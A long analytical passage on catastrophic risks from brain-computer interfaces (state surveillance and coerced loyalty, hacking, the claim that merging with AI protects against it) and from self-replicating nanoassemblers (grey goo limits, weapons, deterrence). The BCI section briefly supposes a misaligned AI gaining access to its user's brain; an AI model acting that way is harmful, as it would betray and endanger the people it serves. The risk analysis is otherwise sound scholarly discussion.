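Both kinds of device can be implanted or worn outside the head. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) explains that electrodes inside the cortex can pick up single neurons but may cause scarring that weakens the signal. Electrodes on the brain's surface do less damage but give a coarser picture. Scalp electrodes need no surgery, but they locate activity poorly. Their signal also gets worse during long use as contact with the skin changes, according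 to *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026).

Interfaces also differ in what the user has to do. *Consent in flux* distinguishes active interfaces, which require a mental task such as imagining a movement, from reactive ones, which require attention to an external stimulus, and passive ones, which measure ongoing brain activity without any effort by the user. Surveillance would need passive interfaces, but the most impressive devices so far are active.

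### The devices of 2026

Very few people have a reading implant. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite a review that found 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another that counted 214 patients under a broader definition. The number is now growing quickly. About 120 people in China have lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* (2026). Neuralink, the American company Elon Musk founded, reported 21 trial participants in January 2026, and its competitor Synchron reported 10 in November 2025, according to a Chinese trade article, 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026).

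Stimulation is much more common. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 244,000 people have received deep brain stimulation since 1997. External devices have also spread, with at least several hundred thousand patients in China alone.

In March 2026 China approved NEO, an implant that lets people with spinal injuries grasp objects with a powered glove. Surgeons had implanted 14 commercially by 5 December. NEO has only 8 electrical contacts, which sit outside the brain's protective membrane (Kovalev, 2026, *Brain-computer interfaces in China*). Neuralink's implant has more than 1,000 electrodes inside the cortex, but even those can pick up signals from only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons.

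Decoding speech is the best guide to how much an implant can read. One system that Mavrych and colleagues review decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. It got 9.1% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% wrong with 125,000. Another reached 78 words a minute with a 25% error rate. A third got 97.5% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000, and kept working for more than eight months in a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Each result came from one or a few volunteers who were trying to be understood.

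Brain stimulation can relieve severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, so it can affect thoughts and behaviour as well as movement. Some patients with depression have improved in early studies, but those studies had no placebo group. Stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch can make people feel contact on a paralysed hand. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received more than 170 million pulses of this stimulation over two to ten years. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped, once for about nine and a half minutes, but none was painful. The researchers supervised the sessions and limited the current, so the results don't show what constant stimulation would do.

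### The argument for permanent tyranny

Rafferty argues that interfaces are a risk factor for permanent global totalitarianism. Written as a chain, the argument has six premises.

1. Interfaces become cheap, precise and common, and can both read attitudes and change emotions.
2. Some governments force people to have them, or take over devices that people chose to have.
3. Reading exposes disloyalty that people have never expressed, and stimulation punishes or prevents it, so revolts and coups stop.
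4. Nuclear weapons protect these governments from invasion.
5. Free countries still occasionally become dictatorships, but dictatorships with interfaces never become free. Eventually every country is a dictatorship.
6. Nothing later reverses this.

The fifth premise makes the argument unusual. Earlier writers, including George Orwell and the economist Bryan Caplan, thought a totalitarian state would be secure only if it ruled the world, because its people could otherwise see that foreigners lived better. Rafferty thinks interfaces would remove the temptation of better lives abroad, so the world could become totalitarian one country at a time, without any state conquering the others.

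The article gives no probability. An earlier online version of the argument did, for the next hundred years:

| Step | Cautious figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous interfaces become common | 70% | 85% |
| At least one state uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% |
| Such control spreads to all the major powers | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches almost everyone | 90% | 95% |
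| It lasts for as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| Product | 0.85% | 5.4% |

For comparison, Caplan gave a 5% chance of a lasting world tyranny within a thousand years, or about 0.5% a century if the risk is spread evenly. But the products in the table include tyrannies that would have arisen and lasted without interfaces, so interfaces must add less risk than these products.

The 70% estimate also needs revising. It was based on the judgement that these interfaces would be easier to build than AGI, which surveyed researchers had given a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. AI has since advanced much faster than interfaces, so the comparison no longer supports the estimate. Rafferty also cites a survey in which 86% of interface researchers expected the technology to reach the market soon. Simple headsets for healthy people are now on sale, but they can't read political opinions.

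### Whether a state could read dissent and create loyalty

A speech decoder identifies the words a person is trying to say from activity in a part of the brain that controls the speech muscles. Disloyalty has no known location in the brain, and one person's doubts about a ruler may produce very different activity from another's. To train a decoder to detect disloyalty, engineers would need correctly labelled examples of loyal and disloyal thoughts. A cooperative patient can provide labelled examples for a speech decoder by imagining reading given sentences aloud, but a dissident could mislead the engineers by thinking about something other than what they asked for.

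The decoder would also need regular retraining, because signals drift as electrodes move, tissue grows around them and the brain changes. Surveillance may still become easier. Neuralink has turned one patient's imagined speech into audible words, according to Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, though no peer-reviewed results have appeared yet. Imagined speech is closer to private thought than attempted speech, but the patient still wanted the device to decode it.

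Even a very good detector of dissent would make many mistakes, though Rafferty expects advanced interfaces to detect it "without fail". Suppose a country has 80 million adults, 1% of them are disloyal, and the device correctly classifies 95% of each group. It would catch 760,000 dissidents and wrongly accuse about 4 million loyal citizens, so five out of six people it flagged would be innocent. A brutal government might accept many false accusations, as Stalin's did. But it would mostly be punishing its own supporters, who would learn that loyalty did not protect them.

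The evidence that stimulation could create loyalty is weaker still. Doctors have used stimulation to reduce the symptoms of some psychiatric disorders, but nobody has used it to make a person love a particular leader. Two of the experiments Rafferty cites on reward and aversion used mice with neurons genetically altered to respond to light.

Causing pain would be much easier than creating affection, and Rafferty argues that a state could punish people for disloyal thoughts until they stopped having them. The state would not need to engineer loyalty, but it would still need to detect the thoughts. A cruder system that punished only disobedience is within reach of present science, but tyrants have always had ways to punish disobedience, so interfaces would mainly add speed and reach rather than a new power.

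### How many operations a state would need

To implant all 80 million adults, the state would first need surgeons. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a disc of skull from Neuralink's first patient so that a robot could sew electrode threads into the cortex. Over about 29 years, 244,000 patients worldwide received deep brain stimulation implants, or roughly 8,400 a year. At that rate, implanting the country's adults would take about 9,500 years.

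Suppose instead that the state opens 1,000 operating theatres, each performing 10 operations a day on 300 days a year. That gives 3 million operations a year, more than 350 times the average for deep brain stimulation. Every adult would have an implant after 27 years if none of the devices wore out.

But they do wear out. One participant in *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) had electrodes whose signal, relative to noise, had fallen to about a third of its first-year level after more than five years. In a Dutch case that Xing and colleagues review, a woman with ALS used an implant at home for almost seven years before her control became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault. If implants last ten years, the programme can maintain only:

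3 million a year × 10 years = 30 million working implants

To keep all 80 million adults under control, the state would need to carry out 8 million operations a year for ever. It would also have to treat complications. BrainGate, an American research programme, recorded six serious device-related events among 14 people over a total of about 33 years of use. At the same rate, 80 million people would suffer about 14 million serious events a year. Fully implanted devices should cause fewer, because they don't need a connector that passes through the skin, as BrainGate's did.

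An external device could be introduced much faster than an implant. Factories producing a million headsets a day, well below the world's output of smartphones, could supply all 80 million adults in 80 days. The main obstacles would then be signal quality and people taking the headset off. If an external device could read attitudes as well as an implant might, a state could introduce it faster than opponents could organise. No known external method comes close to reading attitudes that well.

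A state might also need far fewer implants. If it implanted only its 2 million soldiers, police and senior officials, it could finish in eight months at 3 million operations a year. This smaller plan is more worrying than implanting everyone. Dictatorships usually fall when some of the people who serve them change sides, so a ruler whose officers could not defect might survive a revolt by everyone else. Rafferty mentions Romania as a totalitarian state that a popular uprising overthrew, but the army's defection in December 1989 was crucial.

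### Whether such a regime would spread and last

Rafferty observes that democracies have rarely lasted more than a few centuries. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of collapse every year, which gives an average life of 200 years. There are ten major powers, all free at the start and independent of one another, and no dictatorship ever ends. The chance that a given power has fallen after 50 years is:

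1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The chance that all ten governments have fallen after 50 years is 0.22¹⁰, or less than one in a million. After 500 years it is about 43%. The 50-year figure is too low because real collapses are not independent. Wars and depressions can bring down several governments at once. The example still shows that this process would take centuries unless something made countries fall together. Interfaces that arrived by 2076 could begin it, but people would have a long time to notice.

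The argument also depends on dictatorships being permanent. If each had even a 0.1% chance of ending every year, then in the long run about a sixth of countries would be free at any given time, and no dictatorship would last forever.

One reason to doubt that rule through implants would be permanent is that rulers die. An implant could make an officer loyal to whoever controlled its settings, so a ruler's rivals would then try to capture the control system. The engineers who ran it would have a better chance than most. The winner might be no kinder, but would be free to change course. Rafferty suggests that cyberattacks or an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, could also disable the implants and free the people who had them. A government that had relied on implants for loyalty would then face a population with good reason to hate it.

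Free societies could use the same technology to protect themselves. Officers might volunteer for tests of their loyalty to the constitution, and leaders might prove to one another that they were not secretly breaking an arms treaty. Neither use is likely soon, because both require the same reliable mind-reading that a tyranny would need.

The risk is therefore small over the next fifty years, mainly because the necessary devices don't exist and the spread from country to country would be slow. The risk would grow considerably if researchers learned to read attitudes without surgery, or if one government came to dominate the world for other reasons and then used interfaces on its own elite.

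### Hacking and lasting advantage

A terrorist or hostile state might attack implants instead of forcing people to have them. Attackers could steal passwords and private information, cause pain, or switch off a device that someone depended on. This is a real danger to individuals. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because a flaw could have let a nearby attacker change their settings.

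An attack on brain implants could cause a global disaster only if a large share of humanity had implants that could kill or control them, most of the devices shared a flaw, and the attacker exploited it before anyone could disconnect the devices. Even if a fifth of the world's people had such implants and all of them died, humanity would probably recover. A less deadly attack could matter more if it gave someone command of a government or a nuclear force whose leaders had implants. Armed forces can avoid this by keeping people with networked implants out of those jobs.

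The other route is enhancement, in which a small group could use interfaces to think or work so much faster than everyone else that it gained permanent power. The group would have to gain a large advantage, turn it into political control, and stop others from copying the technology. At present the fastest speech implants are slower than talking, so a healthy person would gain no speed from one. A monopoly would also be hard to keep. Rafferty notes that interfaces need no rare materials comparable to enriched uranium, and that other countries could take apart devices sold to the public and learn how they work. The same facts make mass control harder to prevent.

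### The claim that interfaces would protect people from AI

Musk has argued that brain-computer interfaces would reduce the existential risk from AI by helping people keep pace with it. Vance describes a broader hope that human and artificial intelligence will become one, which people in Silicon Valley call "the Merge". People already use AI through screens and keyboards, but these are slow. If they could exchange information with it directly, they might understand and supervise systems that would otherwise outpace them.

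Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a simple model to show the difficulty. AI's ability grows exponentially:

A(t) = A(0)eᵏᵗ

Here t is time and k is the growth rate. A person's brain has a fixed capacity, H. An interface can connect the brain to a machine of any size, but for a decision to remain the person's own, the brain must do the essential part, and it can exchange information with the machine no faster than H allows. This limits what an enhanced person can decide for themselves, and AI eventually exceeds that limit.

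The model's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, and nobody can yet measure H and A on a common scale. But the model helps to show how little time an interface might gain. If AI's ability doubled every year, an interface that made people ten times as capable would keep them level with AI for only about 3.3 more years, because 2³·³ is about 10. Kitamura suggests adding lab-grown brain tissue to raise the limit, but the added tissue might change who the person is.

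A more basic objection is that connecting a person's brain to an AI does not make the AI safe. A misaligned AI would gain access to its user's brain, while an aligned one could help through an ordinary screen. Supervisors are also limited more by how well they can understand and check an AI's work than by how fast they can type. An interface that improved memory or attention might help a little, but no device has yet improved either enough to matter in healthy people. The timing is also poor, because only a few hundred people have implants that read brain activity, while AI is already doing much of the work that people would need to supervise.

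### What laws and international bodies have done

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use on children. A state that forced implants on its citizens would violate these principles. But the recommendation is not binding, and UNESCO cannot inspect or punish anyone.

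National laws mostly deal with companies and data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat neural data as sensitive personal information. The European Union's AI Act bans some harmful manipulation by AI, and its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and these are the exemptions an abusive government would be most likely to claim.

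Medical regulators check whether a device is safe and works. Chen and colleagues explain that guidance China issued in June 2026 defines a medical interface partly by its purpose, which must be to restore or improve impaired functions of the nervous system. The definition excludes entertainment devices. Kovalev writes that Chinese hospitals can review and start their own human studies of implants, while in the United States the FDA reviews the evidence first. Neither system is designed to stop a government from misusing a device that works well.

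The closest thing to a ban on mass coercion is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which was adopted in 1966 and predates brain-computer interfaces. It protects freedom of thought even in a national emergency, but North Korea is a party to it, so membership does not guarantee compliance.

Rafferty suggests treaties modelled on the bans on landmines and chemical weapons, but expects governments to abandon inconvenient limits in a crisis. Rafferty also suggests encouraging good external devices that only read the brain, so that fewer people want implants. This might reduce the danger from stimulation, but it would also improve the kind of device that a state could distribute to its whole population in a few months.

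## General nanoassembly: self-replication, weapons and physical limits

Brain-computer interfaces already exist in simple forms, but nobody has built even a crude general nanoassembler, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can. A working one could copy itself. People first feared that tiny self-copying machines would escape and consume all living things. Drexler and others who have studied nanoassembly now worry more about the weapons that governments or terrorists could make with it.

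### How molecular machines would build things

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Chemists choose the ingredients, temperature and catalyst, but don't control where each molecule goes. Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines could control this. A device would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen place on an unfinished product, keep it there until a bond formed, then let go and fetch another. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.

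Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny, mobile "assemblers" that could copy themselves. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices that would assemble them into products big enough to hold. The factory would use simple molecules containing common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. A data file would specify the product, as in 3D printing, and the product could be another factory.

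According to Coefficient Giving, Drexler expects each device to position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom, and to perform over a million operations a second. He expects a factory to produce a 1-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. He attributes the speed to the devices' small size, arguing that a part a million times smaller can repeat its movement a million times as often because it has a millionth of the distance to travel.

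A rough calculation shows why the factory would also need enormous numbers of devices. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single instrument that placed one atom a second would take 1.6 × 10¹⁸ years to assemble it, over 100 million times the age of the universe. If each device placed a million atoms a second for 10,000 seconds, the number of devices would be:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁶ × 10⁴) = 5 × 10¹⁵

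At 70 million atoms each, 5,000 trillion of these devices would weigh only about 7 grams. The difficulty is making that many, and the only practical way would be for the devices to build one another.

Living cells show that part of the idea works. A ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in a cell, joins amino acids in the order the cell's genes specify, and the finished protein has almost exactly the intended structure. But ribosomes work in water and make only proteins, whereas Drexler's factory would work without water and make much stiffer materials.

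### The dispute with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In a 2001 article quoted by the Foresight Institute, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that a machine would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

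*Nanotechnology* (2003) contains four letters, introduced by the journalist Rudy Baum, in which Drexler and Smalley debated whether molecular assemblers are possible. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed the atom-gripping fingers Smalley objected to. He argued that the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine has to hold only the molecule, much as an enzyme does. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry but said that they work in water, where nothing can make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. He said an assembler that worked without water would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

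Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, he argued, and a machine that controlled the molecules' positions would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a complicated path that a simple robot arm can't guide them along. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

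Smalley's finger argument fails because Drexler's designs have no fingers. His argument that only a short list of reactions would work is much stronger. A nanofactory could copy itself only if reliable reactions existed for making all of its parts. If a few dozen reactions were enough, Drexler could still build the factory even if Smalley were right about the short list. If it took thousands, the project would probably fail. Only experiments can show how many reactions work, and nobody Coefficient Giving interviewed thought the letters between Smalley and Drexler had settled the matter.

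Other scientists have narrower doubts. The physicist Philip Moriarty thinks the method would work with only a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubts Drexler's preferred route, in which researchers would first build soft machines from proteins or DNA and then use those to build hard ones. Jones can't see how soft machines could be used to build hard ones, but he knows of no specific reason why it would be impossible.

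### The review of 2006 and the state of the field

The US Congress asked for an expert opinion, which a National Research Council committee gave in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee first considered self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without outside guidance, as water molecules do when they freeze. It found this feasible for making materials and simple devices, but not complex machines, because simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes, and the more parts a product has, the more likely it is that at least one will be wrong.

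This problem would also affect a nanofactory. Suppose that one placement in a million goes wrong. The chance that a machine of 70 million atoms has no errors is:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(7 × 10⁷) ≈ e⁻⁷⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³¹

In practice, the factory would never produce a perfect machine. If the error rate were one in a billion instead, about 93% of machines would be perfect. A machine could tolerate some errors and a factory could discard bad parts, as Drexler intends, but the chemistry would still have to be extremely reliable.

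The committee found no specific flaw in the calculations for Drexler's factories, but declined to rely on them because nobody could predict what range of reactions, error rates, speeds and energy efficiency a real system would achieve. It recommended testing the theory with experiments, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes that recommendation. Britain's Royal Society had been harsher two years earlier, saying it had found no evidence in peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. However, it gave the subject only two pages and seems to have been criticising the older idea of free-moving assemblers.

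The experiments the National Research Council described were impressive but very slow. One team used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a tip as sharp as a single atom, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In 2004 Australian researchers used such a tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface so that they could place single phosphorus atoms at selected points in the crystal. The committee noted that if the smallest features on computer chips kept halving every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046. But drawing atom-sized patterns on a flat surface is much easier than building a machine with moving parts.

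*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) describes the technology as still at an early stage, with most applications in specialised, largely unconnected fields. Laboratories can place atoms precisely, and they can fold DNA into large numbers of designed shapes. A general assembler would have to combine atomic precision with large-scale production, work in three dimensions with many materials, and build its own parts.

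### A hundred doublings

If someone did build a machine that could live on its own in nature and copy itself, it could in theory multiply astonishingly fast. Suppose the first one weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. That is Drexler's estimate of how quickly a molecular factory could produce its own mass, and it is close to the rate of the fastest bacteria. All living things together contain about 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. To use it all, the machines would have to grow in mass by a factor of 10³⁰:

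log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 100 doublings

100 × 1,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

For most of that time nobody would notice anything. After 50 doublings, or 14 hours, the machines would weigh about 1 kilogram. With less than three hours to go, they would have used only a thousandth of the carbon. The size of the first batch would hardly matter, because starting with a whole kilogram would save only the first 14 hours.

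In theory, a single bacterium could do the same, but none has, because bacteria run out of food, poison their surroundings and get eaten. Partly in response to Joy's warning in *Wired*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas examined what would hold back artificial replicators in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the environment.

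Freitas began with an even faster machine, which copies itself in about 100 seconds. If copying speed were the only limit and each copy started work before it was finished, the machines could convert the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. In practice, they would be limited by how fast they could spread, the materials available and heat.

The time needed to spread is the weakest physical limit on replicators. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to cover the world from one starting point, but a deliberate release in many places would shorten this. The supply of materials could be a stronger limit. Published designs for nanomachines contain much more sulphur than living things do, so replicators might spend most of their time collecting it. Freitas estimates that this could make replication up to 41 times slower, which would stretch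 28 hours to about seven weeks. Different designs might need less sulphur, so forecasters can't count on this delay.

### Why heat matters most

Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machinery releases heat. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product, which assumes that the designers did not make saving energy a priority. Freitas puts the mass of all living things, including their water, at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Processing it would therefore release up to:

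10⁸ J/kg × 5 × 10¹⁵ kg = 5 × 10²³ J

The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster when it is warmer. In Freitas's simple model, a planet 4 °C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than usual. At that rate, getting rid of the heat would take:

5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months

Freitas rounds this to 20 months. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter, and above 100 °C they would boil the water in their food. The table gives the shortest time for the final doubling at three temperatures, converted from his figures.

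| Average temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C warmer | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C warmer | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| Boiling point of water | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Heat would also slow the population's growth. With a limit of 19 °C and a copying time of 100 seconds, the replicators would reach the heat limit after using only 0.001% of the living matter on Earth. From then on, they could produce only a fixed amount each day, so the last 17 doublings would take about seven months instead of about half an hour.

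The machines would overheat, along with the living matter they feed on, long before their heat reached the deep sea. Most living matter is on land, where the machines would be sitting on leaves and wood, surrounded by a thin layer of still air, which conducts heat badly. The oceans could absorb the heat with a rise of less than a tenth of a degree if it mixed evenly through all their water.

These results make an overnight disaster much less plausible, but they depend heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler has suggested that a nearly reversible process might dissipate only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would almost eliminate the heat limit. Freitas knew of no design that could come close to this. Plants, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture. A machine that had to digest all kinds of organisms would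 be unlikely to use hundreds of times less energy.

The 20 months is also the time needed to convert the whole biosphere. People would die much sooner, so the time available to respond would be much shorter. At a constant rate, the machines would consume a tenth of the biosphere in two months, and if that tenth included the world's farmland, most people would starve.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

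Replicators might avoid detection by working slowly, but they would still have to remove living matter faster than it grows back. Freitas estimates that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter every year. At 10% a year and 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, they would release about 80 times as much heat as humanity's entire energy use, which would be hard to hide from satellites that measure infrared radiation.

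Freitas also considers replicators that would first multiply somewhere else. On the sea floor they could live on methane, but they would warm the water measurably before they had used a billionth of the ocean's available carbon. On bare rock they would depend on sunlight and need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things. People could look for both kinds by sampling.

The airborne case is more worrying. Machines that lived on sunlight and air could block out the sun within two days of release, and existing instruments that measure sunlight would detect them only about three and a half hours before they did so. Freitas answers that sensitive dust monitors could find them much earlier and that their growth would slow once they shaded one another. He also thinks they would be very difficult to build, because some elements that nanomachines are likely to need are almost absent from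 air. His conclusion that every scenario allows early detection depends on monitors that nobody has installed.

Detection also helps only if people can respond. Freitas expected defenders to have nanomachines ready that were as advanced as the attackers'. Joy had objected to an earlier proposal for a planet-wide shield of nanomachines because the shield might itself run out of control. If the first replicators appeared before anyone had built defences, people would have to rely on fire, chemicals and quarantine.

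No one is likely to build any of these machines by accident. Freitas thinks that building a replicator able to live on natural materials would take a long, deliberate effort. The replicator would have to find food, digest thousands of substances, survive the weather and copy itself without help. An engineer who wanted a useful product would have no reason to include any of those abilities.

### Factories that can't live in the wild

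Drexler later made this the main argument against grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarises that paper's message that manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves.

The argument depends on separating two abilities that the word "assembler" had combined, self-replication and the ability to survive on natural materials. A nanofactory could make another nanofactory, so the number of factories could grow exponentially. But a factory that is bolted to a bench and needs purified chemicals, electric power and a data file can't spread into the wild and consume plants. Machine tools can likewise make parts for other machine tools without endangering the environment in this way. Manufacturers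 who wanted cheap products would choose the factory, because mobile machines would have to carry their own computers, power supplies and equipment for breaking down raw materials.

This is a good reason to expect that industry would not create grey goo by mistake, but it doesn't rule out someone creating it on purpose. Coefficient Giving reports that both Drexler and Phoenix consider runaway replicators physically possible, and that Phoenix thinks someone will probably try to make them eventually. Both expect other dangers to arrive first and be more likely. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from strategic competition between countries.

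### Weapons and the loss of deterrence

A nanofactory would make weapons easier to develop and much cheaper to produce. Designers could build a prototype, test it and make an improved version on the same site. They would need only common materials and a small building, so inspectors would have trouble finding them. Coefficient Giving guessed in its investigation that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium.

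Drexler expects a factory to make its own weight in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, 1 kilogram of factories could grow to about a million tonnes in 30 doublings, or three and a half days. In practice, the energy supply would prevent this, because at 100 megajoules per kilogram the last doubling would need about 5 trillion watts, more than the world's average electricity output. But a country that devoted 100 gigawatts to production, about a fifth of average American electricity output, could make a tonne of equipment every second. Its daily output would be 86,000 tonnes, nearly the weight of a large aircraft carrier.

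Such growth could undermine nuclear deterrence, which works because each country expects retaliation if it strikes first. If one country could quickly build enough drones and interceptors to destroy its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival could no longer count on retaliating and might attack while it still could. Phoenix warned that a nation might use force to stop another from acquiring the technology, so a war could start before anyone had built any of the new weapons.

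The danger depends on the size of the lead. If two countries doubled their stock of weapons every day and one had started ten days earlier, it would have about 1,000 times as many weapons as the other. Once both reached the same limit on electricity, however, the leader would be ahead by only ten days' production. Limits on energy and materials might therefore make an arms race less unstable than it would be if doubling could continue indefinitely, provided the leader didn't attack early on.

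Arms control would be harder than it is for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos and watch large enrichment plants, but rival countries with nanofactories would each know that the other could comply with a treaty for years and then build a large arsenal in weeks.

*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply posted to an internet mailing list in 2000, argues that the first nanotech weapons to matter would be better versions of familiar ones, such as jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear missiles. Humanity would have to survive those before anyone could threaten the biosphere with replicators. This order is plausible, but a nanofactory can rearrange atoms and can't turn carbon into uranium, so anyone making nuclear weapons would still need to obtain ore and enrich it.

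It is easier to see how a nanotech war might start than how it would kill everyone, although the median respondent to the 2008 survey gave extinction by nanotech weapons a 5% chance by 2100. If the war were mainly nuclear, many people would probably survive. Extinction would require something that reached the survivors, such as engineered diseases or deliberately released replicators. Lock-in may be more likely than extinction. A country that won quickly could disarm everyone else and use the same factories to produce as much surveillance equipment and as many police machines as it needed.

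Terrorists could also use a nanofactory if people could buy one as they now buy a printer. Drexler suggests designing nanofactories to make only a limited range of products that excludes weapons. Photocopiers that are built not to copy banknotes are a modest precedent. The restriction would stop casual misuse, but it would fail if someone broke the controls, because an unrestricted nanofactory could make more unrestricted nanofactories.

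Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that banning the work would make matters worse, because a ban would fail and would mainly delay responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. Their argument is less convincing for a technology that doesn't exist and has no large industry behind it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 asked their colleagues to stop at a similarly early stage. Freitas had himself proposed an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves, while supporting research on defences. Such a narrow ban would hardly affect industry if Drexler and Phoenix are right that factories don't need these machines.

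Nanofactories could also reduce existential risk. After a disaster, a town with a nanofactory could make medicines, tools and equipment for growing food without waiting for distant suppliers. Governments might also replace nuclear weapons with more precise ones that kill fewer people. It is unclear whether the technology would make the world safer overall, which is a reason not to rush its development.

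### Two appraisals of the subject

Two investigators have asked whether the risk deserves more attention, but only the second recommended that more people work on it. The first, Nick Beckstead, investigated it in 2015 for Coefficient Giving, which calls the investigation "shallow". He relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix, and disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler. He did not weigh the technical arguments in detail, but the people he interviewed generally found it plausible that some form of the technology could work in principle. He concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk.

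The five disagreed most about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow considerably. The investigation didn't recommend spending it, because faster progress might be harmful. It listed other options for a funder but recommended none of them. These included monitoring the field, supporting policy research and helping scientists agree on whether the technology was feasible. Beckstead thought policy research might be better left until scientists agreed on feasibility.

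A researcher with a relevant doctorate, who had put in about nine months of full-time work, made a second appraisal in 2022. It covered a slightly wider class of technologies, including some that rely less on stiff machinery, and gave these estimates:

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Is the technology possible in principle? | 20–70% |
| If possible, when is it as likely as not to have arrived? | 2110 |
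| Will it arrive by 2040 without transformative AI? | 1–2% |
| Will it arrive by 2040 after transformative AI? | 3% |

"Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The 3% was the product of a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology was possible, and a 40% chance that AI would then lead to it in time. The 16% predates the rapid advances in AI since 2022 and now looks low.

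The main reason for the 1–2% was slow progress. The researcher guessed that scientists had come about a tenth of the way in 35 years. They had hardly improved at moving single atoms with a microscope tip since IBM first did it in 1989, and nobody had shown that a structure built from proteins could position other molecules for assembly. The first steps would also have few commercial uses, so companies had little reason to pay for them.

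The estimate was above zero because hardly anyone had tried. Only about $10–100 million a year went to work aimed fairly directly at the goal, and most of that funded methods the researcher considered less promising. A large, well-directed project might move much faster. AI had already made protein folding easier to predict, which would help with the soft route. The researcher also gave some weight to the fact that nobody had shown Drexler's ideas to be impossible.

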